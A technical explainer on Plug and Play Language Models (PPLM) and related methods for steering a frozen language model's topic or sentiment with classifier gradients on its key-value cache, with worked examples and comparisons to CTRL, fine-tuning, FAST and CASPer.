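# Steering a frozen language model with classifier gradients: PPLM and the methods that followed it

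## What PPLM sets out to do, and the terms needed to follow it

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), a method for controlling properties of generated text, such as topic or sentiment, without retraining the language model. PPLM pairs a large language model with a much smaller *attribute model*, either a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier, which scores how strongly a text shows the desired property. During generation, PPLM repeatedly uses the gradient of this score to adjust the language model's internal activations in a direction that raises it. The language model's weights never change, so it is called a *frozen model*. The original experiments used GPT-2, which is now outdated, but the idea is still in use. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya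 and Rooshenas, 2026) also steers frozen models by following gradients on their activations.

The PPLM paper shows the method's aim with three passages that GPT-2 generated from the words "The potato", using the same weights each time. Without steering, the model continued "and cauliflower are both in season to make combo breads". Steered toward positive sentiment, it wrote "chip recipe you asked for! We love making these". Steered toward science, it wrote "was once thought to have no health problems" and went on to report research at Johns Hopkins University. The science passage follows a different line of thought from the unsteered one, rather than just adding scientific words to it. It is also false, and in a longer version the researchers find that potatoes are more toxic "when grown on genetically engineered wheat and corn". PPLM changes a text's topic and tone but does not check its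 facts.

### The alternatives in 2019

In 2019 the main ways to get this kind of control involved training a large model.

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce trained a new model of 1.63 billion parameters on text prefixed with *control codes*. Each code was based on where the text came from, such as Wikipedia, a particular Reddit forum, or an Amazon review with a given star rating. The user types a code and an opening, and the model continues in the style that the code indicates. Given the opening "A knife", the model described a stabbing under the horror code and wrote "is a tool and this one does the job well" under the reviews code. Training took 140 GB of text and about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised chips. The control is good because the model learned it directly, but the codes are fixed once training ends. When Dathathri and colleagues wanted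 to compare CTRL with PPLM on seven topics, they found no matching code for two of them, military and space.

The other route started from an existing model and changed its weights. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took a GPT-2 of 774 million parameters and asked people to pick the best of four continuations. For positive sentiment, 5,000 such choices were enough to train a reward model, which predicts what people will pick. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 over two million sampled continuations to raise the predicted reward of its text. Human judges preferred the result to the original model in nearly nine cases out of ten. But the resulting model is tuned for positive text, so anyone who wants negative reviews or texts about space has to repeat the tuning.

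Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper, adds that fine-tuning can destroy abilities the model already had and that most researchers could not afford to train large models. PPLM leaves the large model unchanged and swaps only a small component that needs little or no training. The large model was GPT-2 medium, which Dathathri and colleagues list at 345 million parameters (Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium* model card gives 355 million). The component is either a word list, which needs no training, or a classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute.

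### How a transformer generates text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. The model is *autoregressive*: it produces one token at a time, and each new token joins the input for the next. In symbols, the probability of a whole text x splits into a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

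At each step the network outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the *logits*. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A small rise in one logit lowers the probability of every other token.

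The program then has to choose a token. Always taking the most likely one tends to produce repeated phrases. Drawing from the full distribution can produce poor choices, because many of the 50,000 tokens are poor and each has a small chance of being drawn. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) used *top-k sampling*, which keeps the k most likely tokens, here 10, and draws at random from those. They found it much better than beam search, a method that looks for high-probability sequences and tended to return stock phrases. Dathathri and colleagues also used k = 10, so a word ranked eleventh cannot be chosen. To get "research" into a sentence about potatoes, a steering method must first raise it into the top ten.

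GPT-2 is a *transformer*, a network built as a stack of layers, and the way its layers use earlier tokens determines where PPLM intervenes. In each layer every token yields three vectors: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To process the newest token, the layer compares that token's query q with the keys K of all tokens so far, turns the comparisons into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the values V:

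attention(q, K, V) = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is a scaling constant tied to the length of the vectors. The rest of the layer handles each position separately, so earlier tokens affect the calculation for a later one only through attention, and only as keys and values. The model doesn't use a token's query again after processing that token.

Practical programs save the keys and values instead of recomputing them at every step. This store is the *key-value cache*, written H. Dathathri and colleagues summarise one step of the model as

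oₜ₊₁, Hₜ₊₁ = LM(xₜ, Hₜ)

where xₜ is the newest token and Hₜ holds the keys and values from every layer. Apart from that newest token, everything the model has to go on is in the cache. A change to H is thus a change to the past as far as later tokens are concerned, although the words on the page stay as they were. The PPLM paper describes the effect as "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

### Gradients on activations

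A *gradient* measures how a result responds to small changes in the numbers used to compute it. It has one entry for each number, giving the rate at which the result changes as that number increases. Together, the entries point in the direction of steepest increase.

Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, the numbers a model keeps from one input to the next. A network also computes *activations*, the intermediate numbers for one particular input, and the same backward calculation gives gradients for those. For example, if a network has a single weight w = 3 and a single activation h = 2, and its output is w · h = 6, then the gradient with respect to w is 2 and the gradient with respect to h is 3. Training would use the first gradient to change w. PPLM uses the second kind, so it would hold w at 3 and change h. Moving h to 2.1 raises the output to 6.3, and w is still 3 for the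 next input.

PPLM adjusts the entries of the cache to raise the attribute model's log-probability for the wanted property. These entries are continuous values, so they can be changed in small steps. This wouldn't work on the tokens themselves because they are discrete, and no token lies a hundredth of the way from "garlic" to "gene".

### Bayes' rule as the goal

Let p(x) be the plain language model's probability for a text x, and p(a|x) the attribute model's probability that x has attribute a. What the user wants is p(x|a), a model of texts given that they have the attribute. Bayes' rule connects the three:

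p(x|a) ∝ p(a|x) p(x)

The formula gives a text a high probability if it has the attribute and the language model would plausibly generate it. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the omitted constant is 1/p(a), where p(a) is the share of all generated text that has the attribute. Recognising a positive sentence is easier than writing one, so the model that computes p(a|x) can be tiny, while the large frozen model computes p(x).

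Scoring a given text with this formula is easy, but drawing a text from it is harder. *Rejection sampling* would do it exactly, by generating a passage with the plain model, keeping it with probability p(a|x), and otherwise discarding it and starting again. On average this takes 1/p(a) attempts. In the PPLM paper, annotators judged 24.4% of unsteered GPT-2 passages to be about science and 4.4% to be about the military, which implies roughly 4 and 23 attempts per success. Uber's article says the wait could be exponentially long, which looks overstated for one broad topic but fits better when a passage must meet several requirements. Unsteered passages from a different set of openings were rated positive 3.7% of the time. If topic and sentiment were independent, a positive passage about the military would take about 600 attempts. An opening like "The potato" would presumably increase that number.

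Gradients avoid the wait. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(x|a) = log p(a|x) + log p(x) − log p(a)

The last term does not depend on the text, so its gradient is zero and there is no need to estimate how rare the attribute is. The two remaining terms move the text toward the attribute and toward high probability under the language model. Both are necessary. Uber's article gives "great great great great great" as an example of the text that results from optimizing for positivity alone.

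### An idea from image generation

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, had already done this with pictures. Their generator network turns a list of numbers, a hidden code h, into an image, and a separate classifier scores the image for a class such as "piano". The procedure computes how the class score responds to each number in the code, moves the code a little, and generates the image again. Both networks stay fixed. The update has three parts:

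h ← h + ε₁ ∂log p(h)/∂h + ε₂ ∂log p(y|h)/∂h + noise

The first term moves the code toward realistic images in general, the second moves it toward the chosen class y, and the noise adds variety. The two ε values set the sizes of the first two terms. The update approximates the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, an established statistical sampler, but omits its step for rejecting bad moves.

The name "plug and play" refers to swapping the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier version of the method whose generator was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures mostly of objects and animals. When connected to a classifier trained on places, the generator produced ballrooms and jail cells, kinds of image that were not in its training data.

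Jason Yosinski is an author of both papers. PPLM adapts the image method to text, but loses some of its properties. An image code can be corrected many times before anyone uses the image, whereas a language model's tokens are fixed as they are drawn. PPLM therefore makes a few gradient updates to the cache before each token and never revises earlier ones. Its update also has no noise term, so the only randomness comes from drawing the token. Dathathri and colleagues accordingly call their method "inspired by" the Langevin sampler. PPLM aims to sample from p(x|a), but no proof guarantees that its output follows that distribution, so whether the text has the attribute and still reads well has to be measured.

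### Three measures of drift and fluency

*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) expresses how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log [P(i)/Q(i)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as P puts more probability on tokens that Q makes unlikely. If P gives two tokens 0.5 each and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.37, so the order matters. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward to keep their tuned model close to the original. PPLM applies the penalty during generation, to the divergence between the steered and unsteered distributions for the next token.

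*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model, preferably not the one that generated it:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) Σᵢ log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here q is the scoring model and n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 40 means that the scoring model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Dathathri and colleagues scored their samples with GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, and unsteered passages averaged almost exactly 40. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, but repetitive text can also score low because later repeats are easy to predict.

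*Dist-1*, *Dist-2* and *Dist-3* measure that kind of repetition. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first two for chat systems that tended to give safe, dull replies. Four stock phrases, including "I don't know", made up 32% of its baseline system's responses on film dialogue. Dist-n is the number of different n-word sequences in the output divided by the total number of tokens. The string of five "great"s has one distinct word in five tokens, so its Dist-1 is 0.2, while a five-word sentence with no repeated word scores 1. Long texts score lower than short ones even when well written, because words like "the" have to recur, so a fair comparison needs samples of similar length and number.

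## Choosing the attribute model that supplies the gradient

The attribute model takes the text so far and returns log p(a|x), whose gradient determines the direction in which PPLM moves the cache. The only formal requirement is that log p(a|x) be differentiable with respect to the cache. Dathathri and colleagues used word lists for topics and one-layer classifiers for sentiment, toxicity and clickbait. Later researchers used much larger classifiers, with mixed results.

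### A list of topic words

The PPLM paper calls a list of topic words a *bag of words*. Its score is the log of the total probability that the language model gives to the listed words as the next token:

log p(a|x) = log [ p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(wₖ) ]

Suppose a list contains only "research" and "physics", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01. The sum is 0.04 and the score is about −3.2. Doubling the sum would raise the score to about −2.5.

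The gradient of the score with respect to a listed word's logit is the word's share of the list's total probability minus the word's own probability. That gives 0.75 − 0.03 = 0.72 for "research" and 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24 for "physics". For an unlisted word, the gradient is minus the word's probability. The gradient therefore mostly raises the logits of listed words that already fit the sentence, so it doesn't matter if the other listed words don't fit there.

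PPLM uses this gradient to change the cached keys and values, which affect the whole vocabulary through the model's hidden states. A change that makes "research" and "physics" more likely at the same time will tend to favour other words from the same kind of passage, whereas applying the gradient directly to the logits would make every unlisted word less likely, including related ones. Dathathri and colleagues point out that in one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word from the list.

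The paper contrasts this with *weighted decoding*, which changes the output probabilities directly. Its version multiplied the probability of each listed word by 11 and left the others unchanged, so it could not make an unlisted word like "philosophers" more likely. Weighted decoding also produced on-topic text less often on average. This is consistent with the explanation, but the paper shows the rise in related words through samples and doesn't count those words.

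The lists came from a word-list website, Enchanted Learning. The space list has 18 words and the science list 48. Some entries are poor choices because the formula counts a token whatever its meaning in the sentence. The legal list includes "will", "state", "party" and "family", and the military list includes "leave", "major" and "front". "Will" is a common auxiliary verb, so it can account for most of the legal gradient wherever it fits, without making the text more about law.

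The space samples show this kind of failure. Starting from "The pizza", the steered model described a restaurant offering "seating space with space to accommodate two additional space spaces". Starting from "The chicken", it wrote about starfish, "the stars that inhabit the inner solar system". Another sample named the discoverer of a potato beetle as "Sir Richard Bedding starling", presumably because the listed token "star" can also begin a longer word. The experimenters deliberately chose openings far from the topic and used two or three times their usual step size on such pairings, so these results are worse than those of a typical run. The ambiguity still comes from the list, and a user can reduce it by deleting words with common second meanings.

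The formula itself has other limits. It has no entry for a word that the vocabulary splits into several tokens. It also doesn't track which listed words have already appeared, so it favours another one at every step, though most users would be happy with one every sentence or two. And it can't express an attribute that depends on how words combine, so "good" counts the same after "not" as after "very". Phrase lists can capture some sentiment, but Uber's article argues that the sentiment of a sentence depends on much more than which words are present, and this is the main reason for training a classifier.

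### A one-layer classifier

The discriminator uses representations that the language model already computes. For each token, the last layer of GPT-2 medium produces a *hidden state*, a vector of 1,024 numbers from which the model calculates its logits. Call the hidden state at position i zᵢ. The classifier averages these vectors over the text and applies one linear layer followed by a softmax:

z̄ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

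p(a|x) = softmax(W z̄ + b)ₐ

Each class needs 1,024 weights and one bias, or 1,025 parameters in total. Training runs labelled texts through the frozen language model and adjusts only W and b until the predicted labels match the real ones.

Such a small classifier can work because attention has already combined information from earlier tokens. The hidden state at "good" can differ between "not good" and "very good", so the linear layer receives more information than a word count would provide. But averaging discards the order of the hidden states, which may matter in a text whose tone changes halfway through.

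For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained a classifier layer with 5,125 parameters on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences in five grades from very negative to very positive. They steered toward the two extreme grades. For toxicity, they trained a similar layer on comments from a public classification challenge run by Jigsaw, a Google unit. For clickbait, they used a corpus of Twitter posts.

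### Getting a gradient past the next token

The bag of words scores the next-token distribution, which changes smoothly with the cache. The discriminator scores a text, so it needs the next token. To calculate that score, PPLM would have to draw a token, feed it into the model and compute the new hidden state.

Sampling a token blocks the gradient. Suppose "delicious" has a probability of 0.30 and the sampler picks it. A tiny change to the cache might raise that probability to 0.301, but the token is still "delicious" and the classifier returns almost the same score. This one sample isn't enough to determine whether "delicious" should have become more likely.

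One option would be to search for the single next token with the highest classifier score. Dathathri and colleagues decided against it because it limits diversity and could lead to degeneration. They wanted to shift the whole distribution so that the score rises on average over the tokens it might produce. Two established techniques can do this:

- *REINFORCE* draws tokens, scores the result of each, and raises the probability of those that scored well. Its gradient is correct on average, but it varies a lot from draw to draw, so a reliable direction takes many draws.
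- *Gumbel-softmax* adds random noise to the logits and applies a softmax that nearly, but not quite, selects one token. The result is differentiable. Making it closer to a real choice also makes the gradient noisier.

The paper says that both would slow convergence, which matters when the calculation runs several times for every token. It doesn't report a test of either. Instead PPLM uses a shortcut from earlier work on style transfer. A language model converts each input token v into a vector called its *embedding*, E(v). PPLM averages the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, weighted by the tokens' steered probabilities p̃:

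ē = Σᵥ p̃(v) E(v)

PPLM then feeds ē, the average of the token embeddings weighted by their probabilities, into the model as if it were the next token. Every probability contributes to ē, so the gradient can pass from the classifier through the hidden state and ē back to the cache. After the update, PPLM samples a real token as usual.

The estimate is biased because ē usually isn't the embedding of any token and the network isn't linear, so the score for an average input differs from the average of the scores. For example, if two tokens have embeddings 0 and 2, the network squares its input, and the second token has probability p, then the true average output is 4p, whose derivative is 4. Averaging the embeddings first gives (2p)², or 4p², whose derivative is 8p. At p = 0.1 that is 0.8, a fifth of the correct value. In a real network the error could also change the direction of the gradient.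 Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge the bias but don't measure it.

The calculation also extends only one token ahead. A negative word that would set up a cheerful second clause gets a bad score because that clause hasn't been generated yet.

### Combining attributes and avoiding them

Since PPLM works with log-probabilities, combining attribute models means adding them up, each with its own weight:

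λ₁ log p(a₁|x) + λ₂ log p(a₂|x) + …

With all weights at 1, the weighted sum of the attributes' log probabilities equals the log of their joint probability if the attributes are independent given the text. The same sum can include both a word list and a classifier.

Adding the scores of two topic lists has a different effect from merging the lists. Suppose the science words have a total probability of 0.04 and the military words 0.0001. In a merged list, the military words would receive about 0.25% of the upward pressure. With separate scores, each list gets a full share of its own, divided among its words, so the military words are pushed up much more.

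The only evidence for combining attribute models is a handful of unrated samples. One, steered toward winter, politics, kitchens and positive sentiment, opens with Vladimir Putin signing a law about oil companies, then switches abruptly to delicious frozen food. Another, steered toward space, law, science and negative sentiment, discusses whether the universe could produce intelligent life. Its closest connection to law is the word "argument", which is on the legal word list. Apparently a text can satisfy several attribute models by turning to each in sequence, or by including a word from a topic's list, without being about all the topics.

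PPLM avoids an attribute by following the gradient in the opposite direction. Dathathri and colleagues did this with the toxicity classifier and sharply reduced toxic output on prompts designed to provoke it. They acknowledge that nearly the same mechanism could make a model more toxic, since only the sign of the gradient would have to change.

A second way to write avoidance appears in Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022), in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*. They express "kitchen and electronics but not electrical" as

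p(kitchen|x) · p(electronics|x) · [1 − p(electrical|x)]

Lowering log p and raising log(1 − p) both reduce p, but their gradients differ in size. When p is 0.01, the gradient of log p is about 99 times as large as that of log(1 − p). This makes little difference for a single attribute, because PPLM rescales the gradient by its length. When several attributes are summed, the gradient from lowering log p can outweigh the others even though the text is already harmless, so log(1 − p) is safer.

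With more than two classes, steering away from one class is also different from steering toward its opposite, because a text can become less positive by turning neutral. To get an angry review, it is better to steer toward "very negative".

### Classifiers from outside the language model

A linear layer on the generator's hidden states can use only the information in those states. A separately trained classifier might be more accurate, but it has to accept the averaged embedding as input. Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) did this in *FAST*, where PPLM was a baseline for their own method. The generator was BART, which generates a new text from a source text, and the classifier was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained model often used for classification. At each step, they multiplied BART's next-token probabilities by RoBERTa's embeddings and fed the resulting "soft" token to the classifier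 after the real tokens.

The two models must share a vocabulary for this to work. If BART assigns a probability to a token that RoBERTa lacks, there is no embedding to multiply that probability by. Chai and colleagues chose RoBERTa because it shares BART's vocabulary. This requirement rules out many ready-made classifiers, however accurate they are.

Their BART model had already learned to follow control codes, as CTRL did, and they added PPLM to strengthen that control. The table gives the share of outputs with the requested attribute next to each classifier's *macro-F1*, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes.

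| Task | Classifier macro-F1 | Control codes only | With PPLM added |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines, short or long | 96% | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| Sentences of paper reviews, nine types | 79% | 76.5% | 74.7% |
| Search ads, nine selling strategies | 88% | 68.1% | 69.3% |

The comparison shows almost no gain from PPLM, partly because the two versions used different decoding methods. The version without PPLM used beam search, which was too slow to combine with PPLM, so the PPLM version always took the most likely token. Chai and colleagues report that control codes alone dropped to 70% on the review sentences under that simpler decoding, so the gradient added about 4.7 points. They also gave the steered distribution a weight of only 0.3 when mixing it with the unsteered one, compared with 0.8 to 0.95 in the original PPLM paper, which must have weakened the control.

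Even so, 4.7 points is a small gain, especially as the same classifier steered and graded the review sentences. The headline result is more informative. The headline classifier only had to learn whether a finished headline was over 55 characters, and it reached 96% accuracy, but steering with it didn't help. A likely reason is that it received fragments during generation, and the first five words of a long headline are short. Its accuracy on complete headlines is therefore weak evidence of how useful its gradient was halfway through one.

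The 88% for search ads measures agreement with an earlier model rather than with people. Chai and colleagues trained the classifier on labels from that model, which scored 70% against human labels.

Madaan and colleagues used outside models to produce test cases for other language software. Their system, CASPer, changes one property of a sentence so that a developer can check whether a program still behaves correctly. It steers a BART model that would otherwise reproduce its input, using either a sentiment classifier or a model that detects place names. By their description, CASPer perturbs the last hidden layer, so its method is related to PPLM's but not identical. Given a review that began "A wonderful little production", the place-name version generated text about a film that takes place in an old London apartment block. Adding such sentences to the training data of a simple sentiment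 model raised its accuracy from 89.9% to 92.0% on Yelp reviews and from 90.1% to 91.2% on IMDB reviews.

The sentiment version is less convincing. One rewritten review describes "the terrible misfortune" of viewing a film "in it's full glory", and ends with "wow" and the remark that everyone agrees. The classifier labelled this positive, but most people would read it as sarcasm. The paper's main comparison covers similarity to the input, fluency and diversity, but not how often the sentiment really changed.

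### Picking an attribute model and checking it

For a topic with its own vocabulary, a word list is the sensible starting point because it takes minutes to write and the user can see exactly which words it favours. Sentiment and tone need a classifier, and a linear layer on the generator's own hidden states avoids any vocabulary mismatch with the generator. An outside classifier is worth using only when the linear layer clearly fails to detect the attribute and a compatible model exists.

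Test accuracy is the obvious first check. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a chat model trained on Reddit conversations, and reported the F1 scores of their linear classifiers. The classifiers scored 90.7 on news topics and 80.0 on types of dialogue act. On SST-5, the classifier scored 77.7 in training but 47.0 on the test set, where the best published system at the time scored 55.5.

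Ordinary overfitting probably doesn't explain that gap, since a layer with about 5,000 parameters can't memorise 318,582 training examples. SST-5 also labels short phrases inside its sentences, and the size of the training set suggests that it included them. The 2,210 test items are whole sentences, which are harder to classify. If the training set did include phrases, the training score is a poor measure of performance on running text, and the test score is more useful.

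A score of 47 may still be enough for steering. Many errors on the five-grade scale are between neighbours such as "positive" and "very positive", and a classifier that makes them can still get the overall direction right. Dathathri and colleagues' SST-5 classifier raised the share of positive passages from 3.7% to 41.5% by gradient alone, on openings mostly unrelated to films. They take this as evidence that a classifier from another domain can supply useful gradients.

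However, the gradient may also push the text toward the domain of the classifier's training data. When steered toward positive sentiment from the opening "The food is awful", the model went on to praise "the greatest rock musical of all time", which is something reviewers write about. This is only one sample, but Madotto and colleagues saw a similar problem with weighted decoding, whose replies had little to do with the conversation and resembled the classifier's training data.

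High classifier accuracy doesn't guarantee good steering either. Madotto and colleagues steered toward three topics with gradients from the same news classifier and kept the best of ten replies each time. A separate classifier judged 93.0% of the science and technology replies to be on topic, 59.2% of the sport replies and only 47.3% of the business ones. Part of the difference arises because DialoGPT already tended to talk about technology. They also suggest that few words are specific to business, since words like "car" and "store" appear in many contexts. A classifier can use such words to tell business articles from sport articles, but a chat reply that contains them isn't necessarily about business.

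With clickbait, the classifier helped more by choosing among passages than by steering them. When Dathathri and colleagues used it only to choose the best of ten unsteered passages, the share that annotators judged to be clickbait rose from 36.3% to 48.9%. When they used only its gradient, the share was 33.3%, and the text was less fluent. Steering with the gradient and then choosing the best of ten gave 60.7%, so the gradient may have helped, but only when the classifier also chose among the results. With 45 passages per variant, both the 3-point drop from steering alone and the gain of almost 12 points from adding steering to choosing could be due to chance.

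So a user should test a classifier on unfinished passages from the model's own output, on the intended subjects, because that is what it will receive during generation. Cutting a few dozen labelled passages off after ten or twenty tokens and scoring them would have exposed the headline problem before any steering began. The user still needs to run a small trial after that, with the gradient switched on and people judging the results, because the clickbait classifier might well have passed every earlier check, and its gradient brought no gain on its own.

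## Changing the cached keys and values, one token at a time

PPLM uses the attribute model's gradient to edit the key-value cache H before generating each token. Dathathri and colleagues give the equations for this. The program run_pplm.py, which Uber (2019) released and Hugging Face distributed with its Transformers library, specifies details that the equations omit and departs from the published method in one place.

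### The steps for one token

Suppose the text so far ends in the token xₜ, and H holds the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The next token then takes nine steps:

1. Run the frozen model on the text so far without steering, and keep its next-token distribution p for comparison.
2. Set the perturbation ΔH to zero. ΔH has one entry for every number in the cache.
3. Run xₜ through the model with H + ΔH as the cache. This gives a steered next-token distribution p̃.
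4. Compute the attribute score log p(a|x). A bag of words needs only p̃, while a classifier needs a further pass with the averaged embedding as input.
5. Work backward through the network to find g, the gradient of the score with respect to ΔH. In practice the score also includes a KL penalty that protects fluency.
6. Scale g and add it to ΔH.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until ΔH has had m updates.
8. Run xₜ through the model once more with the final H + ΔH. This gives the final steered distribution and adds the keys and values of xₜ to the cache.
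9. Mix the steered distribution with p, keep the ten most likely tokens and draw one of them.

Dathathri and colleagues used 3 to 10 updates per token: 3 for the bags of words, and 10 for the sentiment and toxicity classifiers.

When PPLM steers with a classifier, the program runs the averaged embedding through the language model with the unsteered cache from step 1, and it treats the hidden states of all the real tokens as constants when it computes the gradient. An update to ΔH can therefore raise the score only by changing the probabilities of the next token. Without this restriction, an update could raise the score by altering the hidden states that the classifier reads, even if the choice of words stayed the same.

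### Why PPLM changes the cache

Dathathri and colleagues designed PPLM to change the cache rather than the transformer's other activations because future predictions depend on the past only through the cache. Changing a query would not directly affect later tokens, and changing a hidden state in an intermediate layer would affect them only if it altered the keys and values that higher layers compute from it.

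Changing a token's cached value changes the vector it contributes to the attention layer, while changing its key changes how much attention it gets. Suppose the cache holds two tokens with values (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the newest token gives each an attention weight of 0.5. The layer then computes their weighted average, (0.5, 0.5). If a change to the keys shifts the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, the result becomes (0.4, 0.6), although the stored values have not changed. PPLM changes keys and values together, in every layer.

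The cache in step 3 doesn't yet contain xₜ, so PPLM can't change the keys and values of the newest token until it generates the following one. If the user gives no starting text, the cache is empty at first, so the program draws the first token without steering.

### How far each update moves the cache

The rule for step 6 is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, α is the step size, and γ controls how strongly the rule corrects for the gradient's length. (It is a separate setting from γ_gm, the weight used for mixing in step 9.) The length of the update is α‖g‖ divided by ‖g‖^γ, which is

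α‖g‖^(1−γ)

With γ = 0, the update is proportional to the gradient, as in ordinary gradient ascent. With γ = 1, every update has length α and the gradient sets only the direction. With γ = 1.5, the length is α/√‖g‖, so a smaller gradient produces a longer step.

PPLM computes one norm per layer, over that layer's keys and values together. The table shows the result for two layers whose gradients differ in length by a factor of 16.

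| γ | Length of update | Layer with ‖g‖ = 4 | Layer with ‖g‖ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | α‖g‖ | 4α | 0.25α |
| 1 | α | α | α |
| 1.5 | α/√‖g‖ | 0.5α | 2α |

Within each layer, the update points along the gradient, but across the whole cache it generally doesn't, because scaling the layers separately changes the relative sizes of their updates. With γ = 1, a layer that barely affects the score gets as large an update as one that affects it strongly, and with γ = 1.5 it gets a larger one. The score still rises if the steps are small enough, since a layer with gradient g adds about α‖g‖^(2−γ), which is never negative. But it rises less than it would with an update of the same total length along the full gradient.

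This normalisation helps with classifiers, for which Dathathri and colleagues used γ = 1. The classifier averages hidden states over the text, so the next token contributes less to the average as the text grows. Other things being equal, the gradient is about ten times smaller when the average covers 100 positions instead of 10. Setting γ = 1 cancels this shrinkage, which would weaken the steering in longer passages if γ were 0.

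Even with normalisation, an α that works well for one model may not suit another, because α is a distance in the space of cached keys and values, and the effect of that distance depends on the model. In the README for the code, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues warn that the language model and classifiers in the main directory differ from those in the paper, and that the best settings differ by roughly a factor of five. Using the paper's α with that version may therefore give a badly tuned PPLM.

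### A three-word example

A model with a vocabulary of three words is small enough to work through by hand. Its cache holds a single value, v = (1, 0), with an attention weight of 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out the newest token's own value. Each word has an output row, and its logit is the sum of the products of the row's entries with those of v:

- "lab" has the row (0, 1), so its logit is 0.
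- "cake" has the row (1, 0), so its logit is 1.
- "the" has the row (0.5, 0.5), so its logit is 0.5.

The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.186 for "lab", 0.506 for "cake" and 0.307 for "the". The bag of words contains only "lab", so the score is log 0.186, or about −1.68.

The gradient of the score is 1 − 0.186 = 0.814 for the logit of "lab", −0.506 for "cake" and −0.307 for "the". Multiplying each of these by the word's output row and adding the results gives the gradient with respect to v:

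g = 0.814 · (0, 1) − 0.506 · (1, 0) − 0.307 · (0.5, 0.5) = (−0.66, 0.66)

With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, PPLM divides g by its length, about 0.933, and multiplies by 0.5, which gives ΔH = (−0.354, 0.354). The steered value is v + ΔH = (0.646, 0.354), and the probabilities become 0.286, 0.383 and 0.331. The score rises by 0.43, slightly less than the 0.47 expected from the initial gradient, because the gradient shrinks during the step.

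"The" has also become more likely, although it isn't in the bag. Its logit is still 0.5, but the logit of "cake" has fallen. If the vocabulary also contained "gene", with the row (0.2, 0.8), the same change to v would raise the logit of "gene" from 0.2 to about 0.41. A bag of words can therefore promote related words that aren't on the list, because their output rows are similar to those of the listed words.

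Further updates of the same size continue the shift:

| Updates | v + ΔH | "lab" | "cake" | "the" | ‖g‖ at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.933 |
| 1 | (0.646, 0.354) | 0.286 | 0.383 | 0.331 | 0.776 |
| 2 | (0.293, 0.707) | 0.404 | 0.267 | 0.329 | 0.610 |
| 3 | (−0.061, 1.061) | 0.527 | 0.172 | 0.301 | 0.456 |

In this example, enough updates would bring the probability of "lab" as close to 1 as the user liked, so the strength of the steering depends entirely on α and m.

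### A different norm for bags of words

For bags of words, Dathathri and colleagues changed the normalisation to avoid forcing a listed word into every position. They divide by the largest gradient length so far in the passage, M, instead of the current gradient's length. The update then has length α‖g‖/M^γ.

Dividing by the largest gradient length so far in a layer, instead of the current length, reverses the effect of γ = 1.5, the setting PPLM used for all its topics. Suppose the largest length so far is 0.25 and the current gradient has length 0.0625. Dividing the gradient by its own length raised to the power γ would give an update of length 4α. Using the largest length instead gives 0.5α, so the weak gradient produces a short step rather than a long one.

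Dathathri and colleagues report that this adaptive scheme worked better, and they explain that it makes smaller updates when a word from the bag is less likely to appear. The formula for the score doesn't obviously support that explanation. Because the score is a logarithm, its gradient with respect to the logits is largest when the listed words are unlikely. In the three-word example, the gradient's length falls from 0.933 to 0.456 as the probability of "lab" rises from 0.186 to 0.527, so the scheme would shorten the steps once "lab" was likely. The explanation could still be right for GPT-2, where the gradient also depends on how strongly each cache entry affects the logits. Recording the gradient lengths and the listed words' probabilities during generation would show whether it is.

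### Changes carry over to later tokens

In Uber's released code, PPLM's changes to the cache accumulate from token to token, even though ΔH starts at zero for each one. In step 8, the program runs xₜ with the changed cache and keeps the cache that this pass returns as the starting point for the next token. That cache contains all the earlier changes. The keys and values of xₜ also carry some of the steering, because the model computed them while reading the changed cache.

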